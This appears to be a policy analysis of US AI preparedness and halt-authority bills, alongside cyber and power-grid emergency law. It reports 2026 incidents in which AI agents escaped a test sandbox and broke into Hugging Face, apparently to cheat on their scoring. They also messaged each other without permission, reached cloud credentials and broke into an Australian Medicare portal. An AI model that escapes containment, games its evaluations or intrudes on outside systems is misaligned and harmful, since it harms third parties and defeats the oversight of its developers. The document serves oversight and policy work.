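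Outside the voluntary review, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report gives no legal basis for the demand. If officials can obtain suspensions this way, the executive branch can already do some of what halt authority would allow, without a statute setting out when officials may use that power or how companies can appeal. The Pentagon separately labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company has challenged in court. A Cato Institute analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware worried that the government could also use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies that fall out with the administration.

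A statute can protect reports in ways that an order cannot. Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but it states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on some other law. An order also cannot stop a court from admitting a report as evidence or a state from using it to regulate the company. H.R. 9477 would prevent both, which might address the concerns of lawyers who advised against cooperating on weapons tests.

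Funding is harder to secure, because even a statute may not provide it. The executive order depends on funds that Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. Under the bills to put CAISI into law, appropriators would still have to fund the center each year.

Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it. Some of the tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service, so agencies may have to rebuild work they had started. The next president could revoke Trump's order just as quickly, while repealing a statute would take both chambers of Congress and a president's signature.

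A law can still fail because an agency neglects it, as may have happened with section 6601, but Congress can then point to a duty the agency has not met.

### The case for executive plans

Executive plans are quicker to make than laws. The White House finished a framework about two months after the order was signed, while AI bills stalled in the Senate. A plan that starts in August can help with an incident in September, even if it is weaker than a law that might pass two years later.

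Plans made without a new statute are also easier to correct. The administration cut the review from 90 days to 30 within weeks. If S. 5061 became law and 21 days proved too short, Congress would have to amend it. Agencies can update binding rules without Congress, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the law requires them to take public comments and explain each change. That process protects companies from arbitrary rules, though it may take longer than AI developers need to release a new model.

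Rules written too early can do lasting harm. Egan and colleagues cite the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and argue that if officials had acted on it, the country would have lost major advances because of speculative fears. But they also warn against waiting for complete evidence, since defenses take time to build and a disaster could turn the public against AI.

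Officials produced the framework quickly partly because it required so little, which weakens the case for speed. They negotiated with a few large companies, left out open models and did not have to defend the text in public. Errors are also easy to correct only if someone notices them, which is difficult when few people can see the framework or the test.

A better argument for starting with executive plans is that the government does not yet know how to test everything a law might require. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world. A voluntary program could develop those tests before Congress attaches penalties to them.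 This would work only if congressional committees could see the framework and the review results, and if the center that does much of the government's testing started publishing again.

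## How the bills would have applied to two OpenAI incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show what the bills would have changed. In June, an OpenAI agent opened nonpublic files on an Australian government website. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Both happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and neither affected organization had agreed to take part in the tests.

None of the bills was law at the time. The comparison below assumes that each had taken effect by May 2026 and that the agencies had finished their rules, an assumption that favors the bills. Even if H.R. 9477, the mandatory reporting bill, had become law on June 25, the day Representative Moran introduced it, Commerce would have had until December 22 to decide which models it covered.

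### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. On July 8 some agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat on it.

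Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research and did not intend to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, though the agents ran it without the usual protections.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion but that the company did not know which model powered it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The next day, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the link publicly on July 21.

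In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI listed several occasions when its staff had noticed something wrong, and conceded that some could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed the signs and failed to act on them.

These dates come from OpenAI. METR's investigators, who worked with the nonprofit Redwood Research, did not examine how the company had responded. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

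### The Medicare portal

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get nonpublic data from a government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, where it read some internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

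OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. On September 10 the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

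The agency's staff read the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19. Services Australia rated the impact as low.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

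### Whether OpenAI would have had to report

Only H.R. 9477 would have required a report, and only about models that Commerce had designated. Commerce would probably have designated GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model. Coverage of the research model is less certain. The bill does not limit coverage to released models, but Commerce cannot easily designate a prototype it has never heard of, so it would have needed a threshold that applied automatically to any model with certain abilities. Because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack even if the research model was not covered. Whether it would have had to report the Medicare incident depends on which model the agent used.

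Both incidents fit the bill's first category of reportable activity, which includes attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges." This category does not require serious harm, so the Medicare incident's low impact would not excuse OpenAI from reporting it.

OpenAI's best argument against reporting the Hugging Face attack would rely on the exception for behavior that a test is designed to elicit and that is unlikely to recur in public use. OpenAI was running a hacking test, and it later found that its product protections could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

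The argument is weak because the test called for hacking practice targets, not a real company. OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended. One of the models was also on sale, and the exception covers only models not in public use. Still, the wording should be clearer. The exception depends on how the behavior arose, regardless of whether it hurt anyone, so Congress could improve it by making it not apply when a model reaches someone else's system.

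The exception helps OpenAI even less in the Medicare incident, because the agent was supposed to look up statistics and no part of that task was designed to elicit hacking.

### When the reports would have been due

The bill's seven-day reporting period would have started when OpenAI knew, or reasonably believed, that it had something to report. If that was July 20, its report on the Hugging Face incident would have been due on July 27. But the company had evidence well before July 20 that its agents were misbehaving.

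| When OpenAI had evidence | What its staff had found | Seven days later |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | About June 2 |
| June 27 | Suspicious activity came from a hacking test; staff let the test continue | July 4 |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | July 12 |
| July 20 | Agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | July 27 |

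The first two deadlines would have fallen before the attack, and the third during it. Whether any of them applied would depend partly on the exception for tests. The argument for applying that exception is stronger for the earlier events, because OpenAI then had less reason to think the problem had spread beyond its own systems.

It would also depend on whose knowledge counts, because the bill does not say whether a developer "knows" something when an engineer knows it or only when a manager does. The staff on call on June 27 knew that agents were passing messages to one another through a shared service, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand this in early July. Commerce should settle the question in its rules, because a company could otherwise delay a report by being slow to tell its managers about a problem.

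If OpenAI had reported on July 27 and Commerce had decided that the seven-day reporting period began on July 5, the report would have been 15 days late. The maximum fine would have been $30 million, though good faith could have reduced it.

OpenAI's report on the Medicare incident would have been due by August 19 at the latest, 22 days before the company emailed Services Australia, though the bill would not have required it to notify Australia. The company's explanation for the delay would not have been a defense. Because the bill accepts incomplete reports, OpenAI could have reported the access in August and kept investigating.

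### What Commerce could have done with the reports

Commerce could have demanded records, issued subpoenas and investigated, even outside the United States where the law allowed. These powers would have helped establish when OpenAI's staff first knew about the problem, a question METR did not investigate. Commerce could also have alerted other organizations. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents used third parties' accounts and services, and a quick warning might have helped the owners check their systems.

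The bill is less clear about incidents abroad. It allows Commerce to share reports with other "agencies," but the definition it borrows covers only the federal government. A separate clause lets Commerce use a report to prevent a risk to "public safety." That clause does not mention the United States, so it could arguably justify a warning to Australia. The two countries' cyber agencies already work together closely, so Commerce would probably have found a way to send one. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about foreign victims.

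Congress might also have heard about only one of the incidents. Some of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack were still running when OpenAI found the link, so Commerce could reasonably have called the danger continuing and told congressional leaders within 48 hours. The Medicare agent no longer had access by August, although the weakness it had used remained open until September 15. If Commerce had decided that this was not a continuing danger, Congress might never have heard about the incident because of the drafting mistake in the bill's 30-day rule.

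### Whether testing would have caught the problem

Senator Warner's bill, S. 5061, would have given the NSA three weeks of access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The bill would not have covered the research model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, could have covered the research model. The Energy Department could have requested any system above the computing threshold, released or not, and the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the department would have had to choose an obscure internal prototype over models that companies were about to sell.

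The testers would also have needed to run the model under the right conditions. According to OpenAI, the attack resulted from an unusual combination of very persistent models, tasks that may have been impossible and messages from other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A government team that gave one copy of the model a set of solvable problems might have seen nothing alarming.

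In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that testers should examine the methods agents use, not only whether they complete their tasks. An ordinary test of the Medicare agent might have recorded that the agent found the statistics but not how it got them.

Relying on government testing also carries a risk, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking ability, the kind of test both bills would have the government run. The NSA and the national laboratories have long experience with isolated networks, but OpenAI also thought its environment was isolated. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department recommend containment procedures to others, and the department would need to apply them to its own testing first.

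### Whether the theft playbook would have helped

Nobody stole a model in either incident, so neither falls within the purpose of the NSA playbook in H.R. 3919 or the guidance in section 6601. Timing would also have been a problem, since the playbook's final report would not have been due until September.

The playbook might still have been useful if it had arrived in time, because a spy could have exploited some of the same weaknesses. On July 19, agents broke out of their test environment again and reached stored credentials for OpenAI's own cloud systems. An NSA team studying how model weights could be stolen might have noticed how much of the company's infrastructure a single compromised service could expose. The team's advice would have been voluntary, so OpenAI would have decided whether to fix the problem.

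The playbook would not have helped Medicare, because it concerns the defenses of AI developers and the weakness in that case was on an Australian government server.

### The results bill by bill

The table omits H.R. 1736, on terrorist use of AI, and S. 501, on health emergencies, because nobody deliberately misused the models in either incident.

| Measure | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | What the agency could do |
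|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 | OpenAI must report to Commerce by July 27, or earlier if the warnings count | OpenAI must report by August 19, if Commerce designated the model | Warn others, demand records, fine a late report |
| H.R. 9333 | Anyone may report the flaw to NIST | Same | Publish the flaw in a database |
| S. 4230 | OpenAI or Hugging Face may report the incident to NIST | OpenAI or Services Australia may report it | Add the incident to a public database |
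| S. 5061 | Voluntary report; NSA access to GPT-5.6 Sol only | Voluntary report; no NSA access to a model kept in-house | Offer voluntary guidance |
| S. 2938 | No duty to report; Energy Department may test both models | Same, if the model is above the threshold | Demand materials, recommend fixes |
| H.R. 3919 and section 6601 | No theft; some security advice might apply | Does not apply | Offer guidance on security |
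| S. 5105 / H.R. 9914 | OpenAI may warn competitors, or agree with them to pause similar tests | OpenAI may warn competitors | Ask a court to stop an unlawful agreement |
| H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 | Testing only if OpenAI agrees | Same | Publish findings, offer advice |

Under H.R. 9333, OpenAI or an outside researcher could have reported, as an AI flaw, that a model given an impossible task may attack someone else's computers to finish it. No public database has a place for that kind of flaw. The ordinary process for software vulnerabilities could handle the weakness that OpenAI's agents had exploited, which OpenAI reported to the software company on July 6.

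### The delay between learning and acting

OpenAI took 55 days to discover the Medicare access and another 29 to tell Australia. Services Australia then took five days to shut the portal. H.R. 9477 could have shortened only the 29-day delay, to seven days. In the Hugging Face case, it might have saved no time after July 20, because OpenAI told the victim on the day it found the link.

The seven-day deadline is also long compared with the speed of the attack. According to OpenAI, its agents went from controlling one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several systems in under 13 hours. A report filed within a week can help other companies prepare for the next attack, but it is unlikely to stop the current one. The bill's faster schedule for imminent dangers might work better, depending on the deadline Commerce set.

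The bigger weakness is that a company's duty to report begins only when it learns of an incident. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by going back and reviewing its records. A developer that kept fewer records and skipped such a review could have nothing to report. H.R. 9477 does not require developers to monitor their agents or search old logs, so it could discourage them from looking carefully. Congress could fix this by requiring developers of designated models to keep records of what their agents do and review them regularly.

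OpenAI has since adopted stricter internal rules. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but METR did not evaluate the planned fixes. Even so, requiring such alerts and pauses might do more to prevent an attack than requiring faster reports to Commerce.

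On June 27, OpenAI's staff investigated the warning and let the test continue. On July 5 they found a much more serious problem, shut down the affected service and made repairs, but they resumed the hacking tests on July 7. If Commerce had received a report by July 4, its officials could have urged OpenAI to pause the tests for longer, but none of the bills in the table would have let them order a pause.

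An official with halt authority, such as the one the AI Kill Switch Act would create, could have given that order. The official might not have done so in early July, when OpenAI's own staff, who knew more about the systems, thought the tests could safely continue. After July 20 the case for an order would have been much stronger, but by then OpenAI was shutting the models down itself. It stopped all work on the research model on July 25 but found another version from the same family still running on July 29, and an order would likewise have missed any copy that nobody knew about.

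The victims had problems that none of the bills address. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used an openly published model on its own computers. An agency preparing for AI incidents could arrange in advance for verified responders to have access to the best models, which would cost little and might save hours during an attack.

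In Australia, OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the government's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until September 19. H.R. 9477 would have Commerce set up a clear and secure way to submit reports, but it would not require the department to have someone on duty to read them or a plan for deciding who needs to know. Commerce could arrange both without further legislation.

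Australia now plans to require companies to report breaches and other harms caused by AI within a fixed period, though the government has not said how long. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which republishes Australian press coverage, reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare incident. Under the plan, a regulator could test models itself and fine companies, and companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties.

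## What happened after earlier preparedness laws in cybersecurity and the power grid

None of the preparedness bills would have let an official order OpenAI to stop its hacking tests. Congress has faced the same choice between preparation and emergency power in cybersecurity and the power grid. In 2010 three senators proposed an emergency power over important private computer networks. Congress rejected the idea and later passed laws on sharing and reporting information. Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory in 2005 and gave the Energy Secretary a new emergency power in 2015.

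| Date | Measure | Duties on companies | Emergency power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Communications Act, section 706 | None in this section | President may take over communications facilities |
| 1935 | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | None in this section | Temporary orders to generate or move electricity |
| 2005 | Energy Policy Act | Mandatory reliability standards for the grid | None added |
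| 2010 | S. 3480 (never passed) | Security requirements and breach reports | Orders during a national cyber emergency |
| December 4, 2015 | FAST Act | None in the emergency provision | Orders during a grid security emergency |
| December 18, 2015 | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | None; sharing is voluntary | None |
| March 15, 2022 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Reports within 72 hours, not yet in force | None |

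### The 2010 cyber emergency bill

Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced S. 3480 on June 10, 2010. The bill would have created a center in the Department of Homeland Security to set security requirements for the most important private systems and collect reports of serious breaches. Companies that ignored the requirements could have faced fines. The bill would also have let the president declare a national cyber emergency.

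The sponsors thought existing law was unclear about what a president could do in a cyberattack. In February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, staged a simulated cyberattack on the country. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general who played the attorney general, pointed out several times that no settled law defined what the president could tell private companies to do.

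The administration told the senators it might be able to rely on section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, interprets that section as letting the president take over wire communications and even shut down a network. The committee doubted that section 706 allowed milder measures, such as ordering a carrier to block one piece of malicious traffic, or that it covered companies outside communications, such as a power plant.

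Suppose intelligence agencies had learned on July 1 that hackers were about to exploit a flaw in the control software of several large power plants. Under S. 3480, the president would have told Congress about the threat, explained why existing defenses were inadequate and described the planned measures. After the president declared an emergency, the head of the new center could have ordered the plants to disconnect the software from the internet. A plant could have used its own method if the center's head agreed it was at least as effective. The order would have lapsed on July 31 unless the president extended it, and any extension past October 29 would have needed Congress's approval.

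The measures had to be the least disruptive ones that would work, and the president could not take over a company's systems. The power covered only systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. Homeland Security judged whether a system qualified by a combination of factors, including more than 2,500 prompt deaths and more than $25 billion in first-year losses, so most companies would never have received an order.

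### The "internet kill switch"

Critics called the emergency power an internet kill switch. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) traced the idea to earlier proposals, including one from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe that would have let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites. Collins argued against waiting for a "cyber 9/11." Senator Warner made a similar argument for AI testing in 2026.

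On June 23, the day before the committee vote, Lieberman and Collins tried to correct what they called misconceptions about the bill in *Myth vs. Reality* (2010). The committee then adopted a substitute text that required congressional approval after 120 days. It also stated that an emergency declaration gave the government no new power to conduct surveillance, compel companies to disclose information or run private networks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2010), a civil-liberties group, told the sponsors that the substitute improved the bill in several respects. But the day after the vote, Broadband Breakfast's *Cyber-security Bill Moves Out of Committee* (2010) still reported on the kill-switch controversy.

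The critics' concern was reasonable, because the bill covered vital parts of telecommunications networks and an order to a large carrier could have cut off many ordinary customers. But if the committee was right about section 706, the president already had a more drastic power, and S. 3480 would have added a milder, time-limited one. The bill would apparently have left section 706 in place, so a president could have used either.

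The committee approved S. 3480 by voice vote on June 24, 2010, but did not file its written report until December 15, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. ProPublica's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* lists the filing as the bill's last major action. In February 2011, weeks after Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access, the sponsors introduced a new version. That version, which stated that no federal official would have authority to shut down the internet, also failed.

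By 2012 the sponsors had dropped the emergency power and made the security standards voluntary. The Senate still voted only 52 to 46 to end debate, short of the 60 votes needed, so the kill-switch label cannot fully explain the bill's failure. Business groups opposed any federal role in setting security standards, and their opposition alone was probably enough to stop the bill. President Obama then had NIST write a voluntary cybersecurity framework for private companies.

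### From voluntary sharing to mandatory reports

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act became law on December 18, 2015, as part of a large spending bill. It lets companies monitor their own networks and share signs of an attack, such as an internet address that hackers use, with one another and the government. Companies that follow its rules get protection from lawsuits and an exemption from antitrust law. Agencies cannot use the law to force a company to share anything.

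Congress set the law to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse for about six weeks before reviving it temporarily. Disputes over other issues can hold up the renewal of even a voluntary program that requires little of companies.

Two attacks helped turn Congress toward mandatory reporting. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) lists fears of cyberattacks connected to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as another cause.

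President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on March 15, 2022. Once the rule implementing it takes effect, companies must report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can issue a subpoena to a company that does not report, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The law does not let CISA order a company to disconnect anything.

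CISA missed its deadline to finish the rule. The law gave it until March 15, 2024, to propose the rule and 18 months after publishing the proposal to finish it, according to a law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due in the fall of 2025. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, about a year after that deadline, and the review was still pending on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

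Part of the difficulty is that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to the scope, the cost and the overlap with reports they already file with other agencies. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date, nearly five years after the law passed. Until then, most companies can decide for themselves whether to report an attack to CISA.

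### Emergency powers over computer networks since 2010

Congress does not appear to have given any official a general emergency power over private networks since S. 3480 failed. It did grant part of the power the sponsors wanted over federal systems. S. 3480 would have let Homeland Security order a federal agency's network isolated in some cases. The spending bill that contained the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let the department issue emergency directives to civilian agencies.

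Officials also used older laws to require incident reporting. Less than a month after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, using authority that Congress had given it after the September 11 attacks. The order took effect years before CISA's rule, which suggests that an emergency power over one industry can sometimes impose reporting requirements faster than a reporting law can.

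Over twelve years, Congress moved from a failed emergency bill on cybersecurity to voluntary information sharing and then to mandatory reporting. Each new law let the government learn more from companies in general, but none let an official tell all of them what to do during an attack.

### Mandatory standards for the grid

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Reliability rules were voluntary at the time, and investigators found that some utilities had broken them. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress made such rules enforceable by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the industry had created, to write and enforce the standards under the commission's supervision. The standards became mandatory in 2007,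 with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Section 215 did more than the AI preparedness bills would do, since it regulates how companies run their systems. But a new standard could take years, and the commission could only approve a standard or send it back, not write one itself. From 2008, the commission's leaders asked Congress for emergency authority, arguing that this process was too slow to deal with hackers. The House passed a bill to grant it by voice vote in June 2010, the same month that the Senate committee approved S. 3480, but the Senate did not pass the House bill.

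### Grid security emergencies

Congress granted the power on December 4, 2015, in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which dealt mainly with highways. The law added section 215A to the Federal Power Act and gave the power to the Energy Secretary instead of the commission.

Under Energy Department regulations in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a grid security emergency officially begins when the president gives the energy secretary a written directive or determination identifying it. The U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security* covers an actual emergency or an "imminent danger" of one. The cause may be a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a geomagnetic storm, which is a disturbance from the sun that can damage electrical equipment.

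The secretary can then order whatever measures he considers necessary to protect or restore the most important parts of the grid. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2018), an order can apply to NERC, its regional enforcers, or any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. An order lasts at most 15 days, compared with 30 in S. 3480. The secretary can renew it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president confirms in writing each time that the emergency or the need for the measures continues. Unlike S. 3480, the statute sets no date after which Congress must approve.

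Congress gave the department 180 days to write procedures for these orders. The department published a proposal in December 2016, after the deadline, and finished the rule in January 2018. Utilities mostly wanted the department to work through the industry's existing emergency channels, and it agreed to use them where it could. It refused a request to have an industry council vet each order in advance because it wanted to keep its flexibility.

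No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency. The power to do so may still have had some effect, since the department planned exercises with utilities to practice issuing and carrying out orders, which would be useful even if no order ever came.

### Whether the standards made the power easier to grant

The standards probably helped. By 2015 the industry had been under mandatory rules for eight years, and it had an organization that could receive an order and pass it on. The new section borrowed terms from the older one, including "bulk-power system" (the interconnected grid). Just as important, the commission's leaders could point out that the standards were slow and ask Congress to correct that.

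There is also evidence against a simple progression from standards to emergency orders, because emergency power over electricity is much older than the standards. During the First World War, the War Industries Board asked Congress to let the president centralize control over electric infrastructure, but Congress did not pass the bill. In 1935 Congress granted an emergency power in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as a wide power to order nearly any temporary change in how the grid runs.

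The standards therefore came 70 years after an emergency power. In 2015, Congress added a separate authority for attacks and solar storms, and it might have done so even without the standards because fear of hackers was growing. But without them, Congress would at least have had to decide which companies an order under that authority could reach and who would pass it on.

### The older power that officials used

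Section 202(c) has been much more important in practice than section 215A. In May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered its owner, the Michigan utility Consumers Energy, to keep it open. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, the department had never before issued such an order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator.

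The department argued that the region faced an emergency shortage of electricity, although state and federal regulators had already concluded that the plant was unnecessary. The utility had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and its losses passed $100 million within months. The department later issued similar orders for plants in Indiana, Colorado and Washington. Lawsuits over the Michigan orders concern who should pay the costs and whether they were justified.

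A president can also speed up the use of an existing power without Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that an executive order of April 2025 told the Department of Energy to "streamline, systemize, and expedite" its emergency orders. The order also called for a protocol to use section 202(c), among other tools, to keep important power plants from closing.

The wording probably explains part of the difference in use. Section 215A requires the president to identify one of four causes in writing and limits each order to 15 days. Section 202(c) lists several kinds of emergency, adds "other causes," and lets the secretary decide whether an emergency exists. Coal-plant closures clearly do not fit section 215A, but the department could argue that they fit section 202(c).

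### What the two histories suggest

Preparedness laws did not automatically lead to emergency powers. In cybersecurity, Congress passed a voluntary sharing law in 2015 and later a mandatory reporting law, but eleven years after the first it still had not granted a general emergency power over private networks. It did create an emergency power for the grid alone, in the same month as the sharing law. The narrower target seems to have made the difference, because lawmakers could name the industry, the official in charge and the dangers that would trigger an order. An order covering the whole internet raised fears about speech and surveillance that an order to a power company did not.

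The histories also suggest that officials facing a crisis use the powers they already have. The 2021 pipeline order and the 2025 coal-plant orders both relied on older statutes. How an emergency-powers law defines an emergency may therefore matter more than the size of the danger that prompted the law, because later officials will interpret that definition for their own purposes. The limits in S. 3480 and section 215A look sensible for this reason.

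Two cases are weak evidence, and these two are not independent. The same Congress decided both in December 2015, when the grid was one of the networks people feared hackers would attack. S. 3480 might have failed mainly because of its security requirements, the crowded calendar or the coming election, rather than its emergency power. In both fields, presidents could already claim some emergency authority under laws from the 1930s, so neither case shows what Congress does when an industry starts with only preparedness laws. No cyberattack on the United States has yet caused deaths on the scale that S. 3480 was meant to prevent, and Congress might grant a general power within weeks of one that did.

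### Where AI differs

The biggest difference from AI is that in cybersecurity and the power grid, the company is usually the victim. A utility under attack wants the attack to end, and an emergency order mainly specifies how to stop it. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's own models were the attackers. A developer in that position may fear lawsuits or lost sales, so it has more reason to dispute an order or understate the danger.

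Emergency orders for the grid are also meant to keep a service running, whereas authority to halt an AI system would take one away. The Michigan order kept a plant open, and section 215A exists to protect or restore the grid's reliability. Utilities can usually ask regulators to let them recover the cost of complying from their customers, but an AI developer forced to withdraw its main product would have no comparable way to recover its losses.

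In other respects, a government power over AI would be simpler to use. An official could reach the developers of the most capable models with a few phone calls, whereas CISA's proposed rule would cover 316,000 organizations. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, one order could stop it everywhere. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can run copies that an order to the developer would not stop. Grid orders don't have this problem because power plants can't be copied.

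Engineers can tell whether a grid is stable by measuring its frequency and voltage, but researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control of an AI system. Grid operators had also worked under mandatory standards for eight years before Congress added the 2015 power. AI developers have no comparable record, so if Congress granted halt authority now, an official might have to decide what counts as an emergency while responding to it.

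## Whether the AI bills lead to emergency powers or replace them

Preparedness bills could lay the groundwork for halt authority by supplying the definitions, reports, testers and trained staff that an emergency order needs. They could instead replace it by letting members of Congress say they have acted on AI, especially if the bills disclaim regulation or block state laws.

If preparedness bills lay the groundwork for emergency powers, bills that grant halt authority would borrow from them, and the same members would often sponsor both kinds. If preparedness bills are a substitute, they would advance while the stronger bills stall, and Congress would remove clauses that point toward stronger action. The record is short, because both House bills that grant halt authority date from July 2026.

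### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company can obey an order to stop a model only if it is able to stop it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, addresses that ability first. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 90 days to write rules on shutdown. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

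The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, if the company also earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before its system was covered, but CISA could correct for this in its annual update of the definitions.

The government could issue an order only after a "covered incident," which means one of the following:

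1. A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
3. A system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario occurs, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

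Only the item on unintended conduct requires any harm. Nothing that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing" counts as a covered incident. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. If a model helped a few customers' agents evade monitoring software, the secretary might order the developer to suspend those accounts. If the model began attacking hospitals, the secretary could order a full shutdown. CISA would also have to consider including a wider range of responses in its rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

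A company that received an order on March 1 would have until March 3 to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have until April 30 to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would have no end date, and the bill would not require the secretary to lift it once the danger had passed.

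The bill's maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day, but a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Taken literally, this would let a company whose off switch failed during an emergency take a month to repair it without paying a fine.

### Whether the trigger fits the incidents behind it

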